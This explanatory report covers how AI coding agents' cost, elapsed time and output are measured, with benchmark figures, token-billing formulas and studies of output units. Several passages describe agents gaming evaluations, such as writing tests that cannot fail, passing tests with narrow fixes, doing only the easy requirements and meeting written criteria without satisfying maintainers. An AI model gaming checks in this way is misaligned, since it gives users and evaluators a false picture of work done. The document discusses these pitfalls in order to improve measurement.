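# Measuring the cost, speed and productivity of AI coding agents

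## Coding agents and the quantities measured in evaluating them

A coding agent is a program that writes and repairs software by repeatedly calling a language model. A person types a request, such as a bug description, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has a change to return. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples.

A coding agent has two parts, a model and a harness. The model is the neural network that takes in text and produces text. The harness, which some papers call the scaffold, is everything else: the instructions sent to the model with every request (the system prompt), the tools the model may use, and the code that manages the conversation history. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. An agent's cost, like its score, depends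 on both.

Ranking coding agents only by the number of tasks they solve leaves out how much each solution cost and how long it took. Agents differ a great deal on both, so many evaluations now record money and time alongside the score, and some combine these measures into ratios. To interpret a ratio, readers need to know what each number includes, and it helps to start with a single attempt at a single task.

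### One trial from start to finish

Suppose the task comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with an automatic check) that many studies of coding agents use. The agent receives the task text, which is a bug report from an open-source Python project, and the project's files from before the maintainers fixed the bug.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an engineer at OpenAI, describes how Codex handles a request of this kind. The harness first builds a prompt from the instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and command shell, and finally the task text. Software then splits the prompt into tokens. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Tokens that go into the model are input tokens, and those it generates are output tokens.

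The model outputs either a final message or a request to use a tool, for instance to print the contents of a file. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the command, adds the request and its result to the history, and calls the model again with the whole history as the new prompt. This can repeat for hundreds of rounds, until the model produces a message with no tool request.

The evaluation software then checks the agent's code, not its closing message. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which may report that it has booked a flight but succeeds only if the reservation exists in the database. On SWE-bench Verified, the software runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second set passes on the original code and must still pass after the fix, to ensure that the agent hasn't broken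 something else. The agent has solved the task only if every test passes.

The feature of this loop that most affects cost is that Codex resends the full conversation history with every call, because it keeps no copy on the provider's server. In a hypothetical trial, the first prompt is 7,000 tokens long, each round adds 1,000 tokens, and the model needs 50 calls. The last call sends 56,000 tokens and the average call sends 31,500, so the total is 50 × 31,500 = 1,575,000 input tokens. About 96% of that total is repetition, since the trial contains only 56,000 tokens of distinct input.

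Providers store the work already done on the beginning of a prompt and charge less for that part when the next prompt starts with exactly the same text. Tokens billed at this lower price are called cached input. Bolin explains that the Codex team tries to add new material only at the end of the history, because a change near the top would make the stored work useless. When the history nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, which is called compaction.

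### Tasks, runs and the solve rate

A task is one problem with a defined starting point and test of success. A trial is one attempt by one agent at one task. A run is one pass of an agent through a whole set of tasks, with one trial per task, and a rerun is another run of the same agent with nothing changed. The solve rate is the share of trials that pass the test. For example, an agent that goes through 500 tasks three times and passes 900 of its 1,500 trials has a solve rate of 60%. Many leaderboards call this figure pass@1. Model outputs vary, so an agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time. Anthropic runs several trials per task for that reason.

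SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. Its scores no longer distinguish the leading models, which solve more than 90% of the tasks and were trained on some of the answers. Cost studies still use it because its tests run automatically, its tasks are sorted by difficulty, and comparing costs does not require a wide spread of scores.

The evidence against the scores comes largely from OpenAI, which published the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one OpenAI model did not consistently solve. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and others checked for features nobody had asked for. OpenAI judged these problems extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. It also found that every leading model it examined could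 reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks.

Later results make that finding look worse. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code without internet access. It solved 458 of the 492 tasks that worked in their setup and failed the other 34. Even if all eight excluded tasks were faulty and all 34 failures were on faulty tasks, the model must have passed about 40 problems that OpenAI's reviewers had thought close to unsolvable. It may have remembered the fixes, or newer models may have become good at guessing unstated requirements. Neither would be strong evidence of how well a model can repair an unfamiliar program.

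Memorised answers distort cost comparisons less, but they still have some effect. Liu and Han held the model fixed and changed the harness. With one model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per trial as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in solved tasks. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that gap, because every harness used the same model. It could still lower costs across all the harnesses, since a model that recalls the fix may need fewer calls. Dollar figures from this benchmark are therefore more reliable for comparisons than for forecasting the cost of new work.

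OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but scores on that benchmark also rose quickly. OpenAI later reported that the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its 731 public tasks to solving 80.3% within eight months.

### Money, elapsed time and working output

Evaluations of cost and speed record money, elapsed time and working output. Money is normally what the provider charges for the tokens used in a trial, with separate prices for input, cached input and output. Elapsed time, or wall-clock time, runs from the start of the trial to its end, including any time the agent spends waiting. Working output is whatever passed the check, and may be a count of solved tasks or a graded score. Many evaluations also publish token counts. According to the research group Epoch AI, CursorBench, an internal benchmark of the coding tool Cursor, lists average cost, tokens and number of agent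 steps next to its correctness score.

These quantities are used to calculate several ratios. Cost per task is the money spent divided by the number of tasks attempted. Cost per solved task divides the same total, including money spent on failed tasks, by the number solved. Solved tasks per hour is the number solved divided by the total time taken, again including failed tasks. A productivity ratio divides one system's output per dollar or per hour by that of a baseline, the system chosen for comparison.

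Agents with similar solve rates can differ widely in cost and speed, so it is useful to measure all three. In a hypothetical example, agent A attempts 100 tasks at $6 and 40 minutes each and solves 60. Agent B attempts the same 100 tasks at $1.50 and 15 minutes each and solves 50. A is ten percentage points ahead on a leaderboard, but it costs $600 in total, or $10 per solved task, while B costs $150, or $3 per solved task. If the tasks run one after another, A solves 0.9 tasks an hour and B solves 2.

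Whether B is the better purchase depends on what a solution is worth to the particular buyer, which cannot be determined from any ratio taken from the benchmark. If each solution is worth $20, A's solutions are worth $1,200, or $600 after the bill, and B's are worth $1,000, or $850 after the bill, so B is the better purchase despite its lower solve rate. At $100 each, A is better, with $5,400 left after the bill compared with $4,850 for B. The two agents break even at $45 because A's ten extra solutions cost an extra $450. These figures assume that a failed attempt costs nothing beyond its bill, which favors both agents.

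### What "end to end" adds

An end-to-end evaluation covers the whole task, from the request to the checked result, including failed calls, dead ends and time spent waiting for a server or a slow test suite. The alternative is to measure one component, such as the price of a token or the speed at which a model generates text, and assume that it reflects performance on the whole task.

Improvements measured at one layer of a system often fail to reach the final result, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), which reviewed 164 scholarly works along with records from practitioners. Liu and Han give an example. They tested three harnesses with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 45 hard tasks, and mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, used the most tokens, even though the instructions and tool definitions it sends with every call take up only 800 tokens, compared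 with 16,600 in Claude Code. It made 141 calls per trial to Claude Code's 104, and its history grew with each call.

Where a task ends is partly a matter of convention. Liu and Han count trials that hit a time or length limit like any others, but exclude those ruined by an infrastructure fault. The testing company Artificial Analysis is stricter. Its *Coding Agent Index Methodology* assigns zero to any attempt that ends in an error, runs out of time or is blocked by a safety refusal.

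### What a current index reports

Artificial Analysis publishes one of the fuller current records of this kind. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Benchmarks* gives a score, the API cost (what a customer would pay per token), the token use and the execution time per task for each agent, all averaged over three attempts at every task. The current version of its Coding Agent Index, 2.1, dates from November 2026 and gives equal weight to three benchmarks:

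- FrontierCode-AA 2.0 has 132 tasks that call for changes to real open-source projects. The grading asks whether a maintainer would accept the change. An attempt scores zero if it fails an essential check, and otherwise between 70% and 100%.
- Terminal-Bench 4.1 has 66 tasks for an agent working at a command line, in areas such as security, machine learning and system administration. Each attempt passes or fails.
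- SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA has 124 questions about how an existing body of code behaves. An answer passes only if it meets every item on a list of criteria.

The figures below, from late November 2026, come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Code vs. Codex* and *Codex vs. OpenCode*. The effort setting controls how much reasoning the model does.

| Model and effort setting | Harness | Index | Cost per task | Time per task | Tokens per task |
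|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | Claude Code | 58 | $7.51 | 31.3 min | 5.12M |
| Claude Fable 5.2, extra high | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 | 53.3 min | 9.75M |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | Claude Code | 56 | $44.22 | 2.2 hours | 24M |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | Codex | 53 | $5.12 | 25.1 min | 4.67M |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, extra high | Codex | 50 | $0.90 | 12.6 min | 3.26M |
| GLM-5.3, maximum | OpenCode | 40 | $5.41 | 52.8 min | 17.7M |

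The first three rows show the same model in the same harness. Going from high to maximum effort multiplies the cost by almost six and the time by about four, but the score is two points lower. That difference may be chance, but these rows show no benefit from the extra $37 a task. Token counts are a poor proxy for cost. GLM-5.3 used nearly four times as many tokens as GPT-6.2 Astra but cost only 6% more.

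Each benchmark carries a third of the index's weight, so one Terminal-Bench task counts twice as much as one FrontierCode task, both in the score and in the cost and time averages. Because FrontierCode gives partial credit, the index is not a solve rate, and dividing cost per task by the index does not give an exact cost per solved task. The cost figure covers only tokens. According to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarks de agentes de programación*, a Spanish edition of the page from July 2026, it excludes infrastructure, engineering and supervision, and the time figure excludes the time needed to start the test environment and check the result. Many users also pay a flat subscription instead of paying per token.

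Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code tied at 62 under an earlier version, with Astra costing about 60% as much per task. By November, Artificial Analysis had replaced one of the three benchmarks and revised the other two, and GPT-6 Astra scored 53 at the same maximum effort.

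## Choosing what counts as output

Every productivity figure needs a unit of output. The line of code was an early choice, and researchers still use it. In *MetaGPT*, Hong, Zhuge and colleagues (2023) defined productivity as tokens used divided by lines of code written, so a lower figure is better. MetaGPT is a harness that splits a programming job into roles such as product manager, architect and engineer, each played by a language model. On seven small software projects, it used 124.3 tokens per line, while ChatDev, an older system of the same type, used 248.9.

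MetaGPT looks twice as productive as ChatDev when measured in tokens per line, because it wrote 251.4 lines per project against ChatDev's 77.5. But it used 62% more tokens per project, 31,255 against 19,292.

To measure output, an evaluator can count lines, files, tests passed, requirements met, issues resolved, or changes that a project's maintainers would accept, listed here roughly from least to most strict. An agent can raise any of these counts without doing more useful work, though the stricter units make that harder.

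### Lines of code

A script can count the lines in the finished files without running the program, sometimes after removing comments and blank lines. The count measures how much code there is, but not whether the code works or whether the task needed it.

Dividing tokens by lines favors long programs because some of the tokens don't depend on length. An agent has to read the request and plan the program regardless of how much code it writes. Suppose this takes 20,000 tokens and each line takes another 20. A 100-line solution uses 22,000 tokens, or 220 per line. A 400-line solution to the same problem uses 28,000 tokens, or 70 per line. An agent that writes the longer solution uses 27% more tokens but is about three times as productive by this measure.

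MetaGPT's programs seemed better than ChatDev's. People rated how well they ran at 3.75 against 2.25, on a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless). The longer programs may well have done more, but the evidence for that is the ratings, not the line count. In another experiment, Hong and colleagues varied the roles in the team. A team without an architect wrote 205 lines for $1.25 and was rated 2.0. With an architect, it wrote 191 lines for $1.39 and was rated 4.0. The team without an architect cost less per line, at 0.61 cents against 0.73, despite its lower rating.

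The measure is still in use. In *TraceDev*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a newer multi-role system on written requirements from two real applications, the tourism system ETOUR and the education system SMOS. With the model Gemini-2.5-Flash, TraceDev used slightly more tokens than ChatDev on ETOUR. Chen and colleagues respond that TraceDev had higher "code productivity" because it used 268 tokens per line, compared with about 320 for ChatDev. They do not report the figure for MetaGPT, but it can be calculated from their data.

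| Task set | System | Tokens | Lines | Tokens per line | How well it ran (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftwareDev (2023) | ChatDev | 19,292 | 77.5 | 249 | 2.25 |
| SoftwareDev (2023) | MetaGPT | 31,255 | 251.4 | 124 | 3.75 |
| ETOUR (2026) | ChatDev | 98,766 | 308.2 | 320 | 2.80 |
| ETOUR (2026) | MetaGPT | 219,758 | 253.0 | 869 | 2.26 |
| ETOUR (2026) | TraceDev | 109,541 | 408.8 | 268 | 3.60 |

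The two studies rank ChatDev and MetaGPT in opposite orders. They used different tasks and models, and Chen and colleagues left out comments and blank lines, so the results do not contradict each other. But tokens per line is not a stable property of a system, since MetaGPT's figure is seven times as high in the second study as in the first.

TraceDev also did best on the quality measures, so the ratio happened to rank the best system first. But another result in the same paper gives a reason to doubt the ratio. When Chen and colleagues ran TraceDev on DeepSeek-V3.2 without the role that writes and runs tests, its output fell only from 416 to 409 lines per task, while its success rate fell from 47.2% to 13.9%.

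In an earlier study, ranking by tokens per line would probably have favored the worse method. Ha, Kien and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Classical Software Process Models as Coordination Mechanisms for LLM-Based Software Generation*, built 11 small programs with four models and three ways of organizing the roles, for 132 trials in all. Dividing median tokens by median lines gives about 29 tokens per line for Waterfall, where each role hands its work to the next without going back, and about 53 for Agile, where the roles work in repeated short cycles. Yet the median Waterfall program failed every manual test, while the median Agile program failed 40%. The evidence on quality is weak (p = 0.041), and Ha and colleagues call Agile's advantage tentative.

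### Much code and nothing finished

The most extreme case comes from *Is a team only as strong as its weakest link?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used the MetaGPT framework to simulate a five-role software team writing the game Snake. The researchers tried ten language models, one at a time, and repeated each setup about ten times. They calculated the completion rate from six equally weighted function points, meaning things the finished game should do.

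The strongest models completed some or all of the function points. The weakest gave up after writing a bare framework, so they produced few lines and used many tokens per line. Teams running on models between these two groups, just below the ability the task required, wrote a lot of code with few tokens per line but completed none of the function points. Xu and colleagues call this the "Sisyphus Predicament", after the figure in Greek myth who pushes a boulder uphill forever. A manager who tracked only the line count would have thought these teams were doing well until delivery.

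Xu and colleagues define efficiency in two opposite ways. Their formula uses tokens per line, where lower is better, but their comparison of teams with one weak member uses lines per thousand tokens, where higher is better. Readers have to check which definition a given chart uses.

Their productivity ratio is a different measure. For each trial they divide the completion rate by the cost, and then they average over trials:

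productivity ratio = average of (R ÷ C)

Here R is the share of function points completed, and C is tokens used times the price per token, summed over the five roles. A team that completes three of six function points for $0.10 scores 0.5 ÷ 0.10 = 5. A team that completes none scores zero, however many lines it writes. This fixes the main fault of tokens per line. However, the ratio cannot distinguish a team that wrote thousands of useless lines from one that barely started, since both score zero.

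Xu and colleagues also gave a strong team one weak member at a time. A weak engineer made the project fail, even though efficiency stayed high. A weak tester lowered the completion rate but improved efficiency and reduced costs, because the tester sent less work back to the engineer. An agent can therefore improve its output per token by testing less.

The study covers one small game and uses models far less capable than today's, so we can't use it to estimate how often current agents end up in this state. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the game, and it could recur wherever a task is slightly too hard for the model.

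### Files

File count is hardly a stricter measure of output than line count. Chen and colleagues treat the number of files as a sign of modularity, meaning that the program consists of separate parts that a developer can change one at a time. TraceDev wrote about 12 files per task on ETOUR, while the other two systems wrote about five. In the tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the role that designs the program reduced the number of files from 15 to five and halved the lines of code.

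Dividing a program sensibly into files makes it easier to maintain, but an agent can also raise the file count by splitting one file into several, and nobody checks whether the splits help. The median Agile project in the study by Ha and colleagues had 37 files and 578 lines, or around 16 lines per file. Somebody would have to read the code to find out whether that is good design or clutter.

### Tests passed

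Counting tests is the first approach that requires running the program. A test gives the program an input and compares the result with the expected one. For ETOUR, Chen and colleagues had a language model write tests from the requirements and the original code, then kept those that the original code passed. This left 962 tests for 58 use cases, which are step-by-step descriptions of something a user does with the system. TraceDev passed 53.6% of the tests.

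That figure is hard to interpret because there are about 17 tests per use case. The same number of passed tests could mean that half of the use cases work completely and the rest not at all, or that every use case passes half of its tests and none is usable.

Giving partial credit for each test passed also rewards doing nothing. Suppose a task in SWE-bench Verified has two tests that fail because of the bug and 98 that already pass. An agent that changes nothing would score 98%, but it gets no credit under the benchmark's actual rule, which requires every test to pass.

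Tests that the agent writes itself are an even worse unit of output, because an agent can write any number of tests that cannot fail. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the company Cognition's original description of the benchmark, offers a good remedy. The grading software runs the agent's tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes there has not detected the problem.

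### Requirements met

A requirement is one thing the user asked the program to do, and checking it usually takes several tests. Evaluators can count each passing test, or count a requirement only if all its tests pass. E2EDev, a benchmark for building whole applications, has a score that uses the second method.

The choice of output can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose a program has ten requirements with five tests each, and a requirement is met only when all five of its tests pass. Agent A passes four of the five tests for every requirement. Agent B passes all five for six of the requirements and none for the other four. A passes 80% of the tests and B passes 60%, but B meets six requirements and A meets none. If each agent spent $3, A is cheaper per passed test, at 7.5 cents against 10. B costs 50 cents per requirement met, and A's cost per requirement is undefined because it met none.

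The all-or-nothing rule is closer to what users care about, since they can't rely on a payment page that works in only four cases out of five. But it is also more sensitive to bad tests. If each test has a 3% chance of rejecting correct code, and these errors are independent, correct code has a 14% chance of failing a requirement with five tests.

Requirements can also depend on one another. Suppose users must log in before they can upload a photo, and must upload a photo before they can share it. The login is broken, but uploading and sharing work when the test software starts from a state in which a user is already logged in. The agent has met two of the three requirements if each is counted independently, but none if a requirement counts only when its prerequisites also work. DevAI, a benchmark of machine-learning projects, reports results both ways.

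The right count depends on the purpose. The stricter count fits someone who intends to use the program as delivered, since they have received nothing they can use. A developer who can repair the login in ten minutes has received most of a program, so the looser count is more accurate for them. An evaluator should state which count the figure uses, because a single early fault can put an agent near the top of one ranking and at the bottom of the other.

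An agent can raise its count of requirements met by doing the easy ones. The count also depends heavily on how finely someone divided the list. With equal weights, such as the sixths in the Snake study, a hard function counts as the same amount of work as a trivial one. Lists also leave out requirements that their writers took for granted.

### Issues resolved

An issue is a bug report or request on a project's public tracker. Its advantage over a requirement from a researcher's list is that somebody working with the software wanted the change.

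SWE-bench's hidden tests for an issue come from the change that the project's developers made to resolve it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, developers write such tests to validate one specific change, so the tests can reject other correct solutions. Estimates of how often this and other faults occur vary. Epoch AI put the share of flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified at between 5% and 10%. OpenAI's audit covered only part of the benchmark but found about 82 faulty tasks, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

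In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents at 12 organizations and surveyed another 80. Eighteen of the 20 interviewees said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's work was good. One pointed out that evaluators use existing tests because they are available, even though an agent may have found a better solution than the tests allow. Another said, "Once a metric becomes widely accepted, people start gaming it."

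The tests can also be too lenient. An agent can raise its count of resolved issues with a narrow fix that passes the tests but leaves the same bug in nearby code. It can also produce working code that nobody on the project would want to maintain.

### Changes a maintainer would merge

Maintainers decide what goes into a project. A contributor sends them a proposed change, called a pull request or PR, and they merge it, reject it or ask for revisions. How often would they merge changes that pass SWE-bench's tests?

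For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the research organization METR had four maintainers of three projects review 296 changes by AI agents, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each change. METR also included 47 changes by human developers that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as the ceiling and expressed the agents' results as a share of it.

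After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. They rejected some for style or project conventions, and others because they found that the change broke other code or did not fix the bug. METR also tried a looser standard, counting any change the maintainer thought was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, and the scores were again about half.

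If an agent costs $4 per solved task and maintainers would accept half of its solutions, it costs $8 per acceptable change. Without the adjustment for the 68%, acceptance rates were a third to a half of the test scores, so the cost per acceptable change would be two to three times the cost per solved task. A buyer whose reviewers are strict should probably use the unadjusted figure, because strict reviewers will also reject good human work.

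METR gives several caveats to this result. Unlike human contributors, the agents had only one attempt and could not respond to comments. The reviewers could not run the project's usual automatic checks. On the other hand, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and more capable models may do better. METR found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, but not when the sample included only the leading model of each period.

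FrontierCode is an automatic benchmark that is meant to reflect maintainers' judgment. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the criteria for scoring each task. A change must meet the essential ones, called blocking criteria, to score above zero. Tests check some criteria, and a language model checks others, such as readability.

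In one task that Lu and colleagues describe, the agent had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the other lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, so no ordinary test would fail. But the change fails the maintainer's criteria, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line of those warnings.

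Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Many of the criteria require the agent to be thorough and do what it could have inferred from the request and the code, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the report mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on version 1.1 and 45.5% on version 2.0. The open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%.

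The stricter version therefore makes a cheap model look worse. Kimi K3 had 81% of Opus 5.5's score on the old version and 39% on the new one. If the relative cost of the two models had stayed the same, Kimi K3's output per dollar would have fallen by about half relative to Opus 5.5's. SWE-2 also drops from third to sixth among the eight models that Cognition compares. Higher standards only partly explain these changes, because the tasks also became harder, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines than before.

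FrontierCode's weakness is that no maintainer looks at the agent's change. The maintainers wrote down their standards in advance, and an agent can meet the written criteria, or pass the language model's check of them, without satisfying the maintainers. To reduce this risk, Lu and colleagues had each task's author try to pass with a deliberately lazy solution, and they used Cognition's own coding agent, Devin, to look for loopholes. Cognition sells Devin, so it has a stake in how coding agents are judged. It also keeps the tasks private, which protects them from ending up in training data but prevents outsiders from checking them.

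Counting merged changes gives an agent, or the person running it, a reason to split one piece of work into five small pull requests. A benchmark prevents this because its set of tasks is fixed.

### Line counts as a warning signal

Code volume has become an even worse measure of output now that agents write so much code. One engineer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues reported writing no code personally for six months while submitting probably more than 100,000 lines. Sixteen of the 20 people interviewed said agents had made writing code faster, and none said slower. But several said the effort had moved elsewhere, mainly to reviewing what the agents produce. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that enters a system faster than its developers can understand it. On this view, 100,000 lines are partly a burden, since somebody has to read them or take the risk of not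 doing so.

Lines of code are still worth counting, though not as a measure of output. They are easy to count without a judge, and an unusual count often means that something has gone wrong. A very low count suggests missing functions, as when TraceDev ran without its designer. Xu and colleagues used a high count with a completion rate of zero to identify teams that were doing a lot of work without making progress.

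FrontierCode already uses line counts in this way. Its criteria can limit the number of changed lines, the net growth of the code and the number of files modified, so a change that rewrites half the project to fix a small bug does not pass. Such limits are best set by comparison with a good solution to the same task. In METR's sample, the human developers' fixes changed about 17 lines on average. An agent that changes 300 lines to fix one of those bugs may have a good reason, but a reviewer should ask for it before merging.

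## Calculating what a run costs in money

To compare an agent's output with the money spent, an evaluator needs to know what each trial cost. Providers charge for the tokens in each call, so the evaluator usually has to calculate that cost from the token counts returned with each response.

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, divide the tokens in a call into four kinds, each with its own price:

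- Uncached input is new text that the provider processes but does not store.
- Cached input is text that the provider stored during an earlier call.
- Cache writes are new text that the provider processes and also stores, so that later calls can reuse it.
- Output is everything the model generates, including hidden reasoning.

The cost of a call is then:

cost = (uncached input × its price) + (cached input × its price) + (cache writes × their price) + (output × its price)

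The cost of a trial is the total cost of its calls, and the cost of a run is the total cost of its trials, including trials in which the agent didn't solve the task.

### Why input grows with the square of the number of steps

The first call in a trial sends a preamble of P tokens, made up of the system prompt, the tool definitions and the task. The harness resends the whole history with every call, so if every step adds a tokens, the second call sends P + a tokens, the third sends P + 2a, and the nth sends P + (n − 1)a. Over n calls the preamble accounts for nP tokens. The additions account for a × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1)), and the sum in brackets equals n(n − 1)/2. So:

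total input = nP + a·n(n − 1)/2

In a long trial the second term is much the larger, and it grows roughly with the square of n.

Suppose the preamble is 10,000 tokens long, each step adds 2,000 tokens, and the trial takes 50 steps. Of the 2,000 tokens, the model generates 500 and the tools return the rest. Total input is 500,000 tokens from the preamble + 2,450,000 from the additions = 2,950,000 tokens. The preamble and the 49 additions that followed it account for 108,000 new tokens, and the other 2,842,000 are repeats.

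The table shows the cost of this trial at illustrative prices of $3 per million input tokens, $0.30 per million cached input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. The last column adds a 25% surcharge for cache writes.

| | Tokens | No caching | Caching | Caching, with write charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 108,000 | $0.324 | $0.324 | $0.405 |
| Repeated input | 2,842,000 | $8.526 | $0.853 | $0.853 |
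| Output | 25,000 | $0.375 | $0.375 | $0.375 |
| Total | 2,975,000 | $9.23 | $1.55 | $1.63 |

Caching cuts the bill by 83%, but *FlowPlan* (2026) points out that it doesn't reduce the number of tokens the model processes. Repeated input still makes up 55% of the remaining $1.55. If the same agent needed 100 steps, twice as many, it would send 10.9 million input tokens, and the bill with caching would roughly triple to $4.58, excluding cache-write charges.

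The cost of a piece of text also depends on when it enters the history. A 10,000-token log file that first appears in call 5 costs $0.03 as new input and another $0.135 as cached input over the next 45 calls. If it first appears in call 45, the cached input costs only $0.015 over the remaining 5 calls.

In real trials, steps add different amounts, and a harness that compacts its history limits the growth. But the formula is good enough to explain many of the measurements below.

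### Cache prices and what breaks the discount

In late 2026, Park and colleagues paid $4.40 per million tokens for uncached input to Claude Opus 5.5, $0.22 for cached input, $5.50 for cache writes and $22 for output. At those prices the 50-step trial costs $1.77, only 8% more than the $1.63 in the table, even though Opus 5.5's input and output prices are both 47% above the illustrative ones. The difference is small because cached input costs 5% of the normal input price instead of 10%. For a long trial, the price of cached input can matter more than the input and output prices that people usually quote.

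The discount applies only while the stored text exists and matches the text being sent. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, used Anthropic's rate for text stored for five minutes, and *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) used a 30-minute rate for an OpenAI model. If the stored text expires while an agent waits for a slow test suite, the provider charges full price for the whole history on the next call. At call 50 of the example, that would add about $0.29.

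A change near the top of the prompt has the same effect on every call. *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, from the Belgian technology institute imec, found that one release of Claude Code had broken caching, cutting the share of input that came from the cache from 97% to 30%. The researchers were using their own rented hardware, so they saw slower responses instead of a higher token bill. At the example's prices, a 30% share would raise the cost of the 50-step trial from $1.55 to about $6.84.

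Shortening the conversation history also adds costs. On 100 coding tasks, Park and colleagues replaced finished parts of the conversation with summaries. Cached input fell by 25%, but the total cost fell by only 6%. New input rose by 24%, partly because the provider had to process the rewritten history from scratch and partly because the agent went back for information the summaries had dropped.

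Very long prompts can bring a surcharge. For some models, OpenAI charges twice the usual price for input and 1.5 times the usual price for output on any call with more than 272,000 input tokens. The agent in the example would reach that point at call 133. An evaluator who multiplies a trial's total tokens by a single price will miss the surcharge, which depends on the size of each call.

### What belongs in the bill

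A complete bill includes every model call the agent caused, including those made by subagents (extra copies of the agent that the main one starts for part of the job) and by any smaller helper model the harness uses for jobs such as summarizing the history. It also includes retries and calls that timed out after the provider had begun charging. Calls to a model that grades the finished work are a cost of the evaluation and should be left out.

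A cost calculation can easily miss failed requests, which may still be billed. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) describes a request that was interrupted before it returned an answer but still appeared on Anthropic's billing page, for $0.0076. That request was one short math question. A coding agent's interrupted call could cost far more, because it may carry 100,000 tokens of history. The paper also compares the totals calculated from token counts with the providers' billing pages, and for the main experiment they agreed to the cent. This comparison is one of the few checks that would catch a missing category of charges.

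Evaluators can just as easily count tokens twice. Some providers include cached tokens in the total input count, so the evaluator must subtract them before applying the full price, as *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) does for one OpenAI model. Without the subtraction, the 50-step trial would seem to cost $10.08, more than it costs without caching. Reasoning tokens can also be counted twice, because the output count normally includes them. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* counts them once, includes retries, and leaves out requests for which no usage data survived.

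Leaving out a request makes the total too low, and recording its cost as zero has the same effect but is harder to notice. According to *Cost Tracking*, the documentation for a tool from the Stanford research group Hazy Research, the tool returns $0 for any model missing from its price table, as models that users run themselves often are. A reader could mistake such a model for a free one. It is better to mark the cost as unknown, as *Same Scores, Different Decisions* does.

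Published cost formulas can contain errors. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's price as $1.25 per million input tokens and $0.125 per million cached input tokens, a tenth as much, but their printed formula sets the cached price at a fifth of the input price. If they used the same factor in their calculations, they overstated GPT-5's costs.

Some studies leave out some costs on purpose. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists only output prices, excluding input tokens, caching and batch discounts, and tool fees. This may be reasonable for short questions with long answers. For the 50-step coding trial, output prices alone would give $0.375, a quarter of the total cost.

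### List prices, discounts and subscriptions

The same token use can cost different amounts, depending on which prices the evaluator applies. Most studies use list prices, the public rates for customers who pay per token. List prices are easy to check, but they vary by date and sometimes by time of day or place. *MS-Eval* (2026) used DeepSeek's peak-hour price, converted Chinese prices at 6.71 yuan to the dollar, and applied the developer's permanent 50% discount to MiniMax-M3. Park and colleagues paid 10% above the standard rates because they bought access through a regional Amazon service.

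All of these choices are defensible, but they can change how models compare on cost. Without the discount, MiniMax-M3's estimated cost would double while the other models' costs stayed the same. Researchers should therefore publish the count for each of the four kinds of token, so that readers can apply their own prices.

The cost of a task is harder to calculate under a subscription, because the subscriber pays a flat fee and one more task costs nothing until the plan's limit is reached. The average cost per task depends on how much the subscriber uses the plan. A $200 monthly fee comes to $0.50 a task for someone who runs 400 tasks a month and $5 for someone who runs 40. Bai and colleagues argue that flat fees suit chat products because a typical user consumes a predictable number of tokens, while an agent can use a great many even on a simple task. A subscription price may therefore be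 a poor guide to what the provider spends on a given task, and the terms may change.

### Renting or owning the hardware

Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own graphics processors (GPUs) pays for time instead of tokens. The cost is the elapsed time multiplied by the hourly rate, so it includes time when the GPUs sit idle while a test suite runs. imec measured this cost for two models on 64 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Qwen3.8-27B ran on one Nvidia H200, which rents for $4.54 an hour, and GLM-5.3-Flash ran on four.

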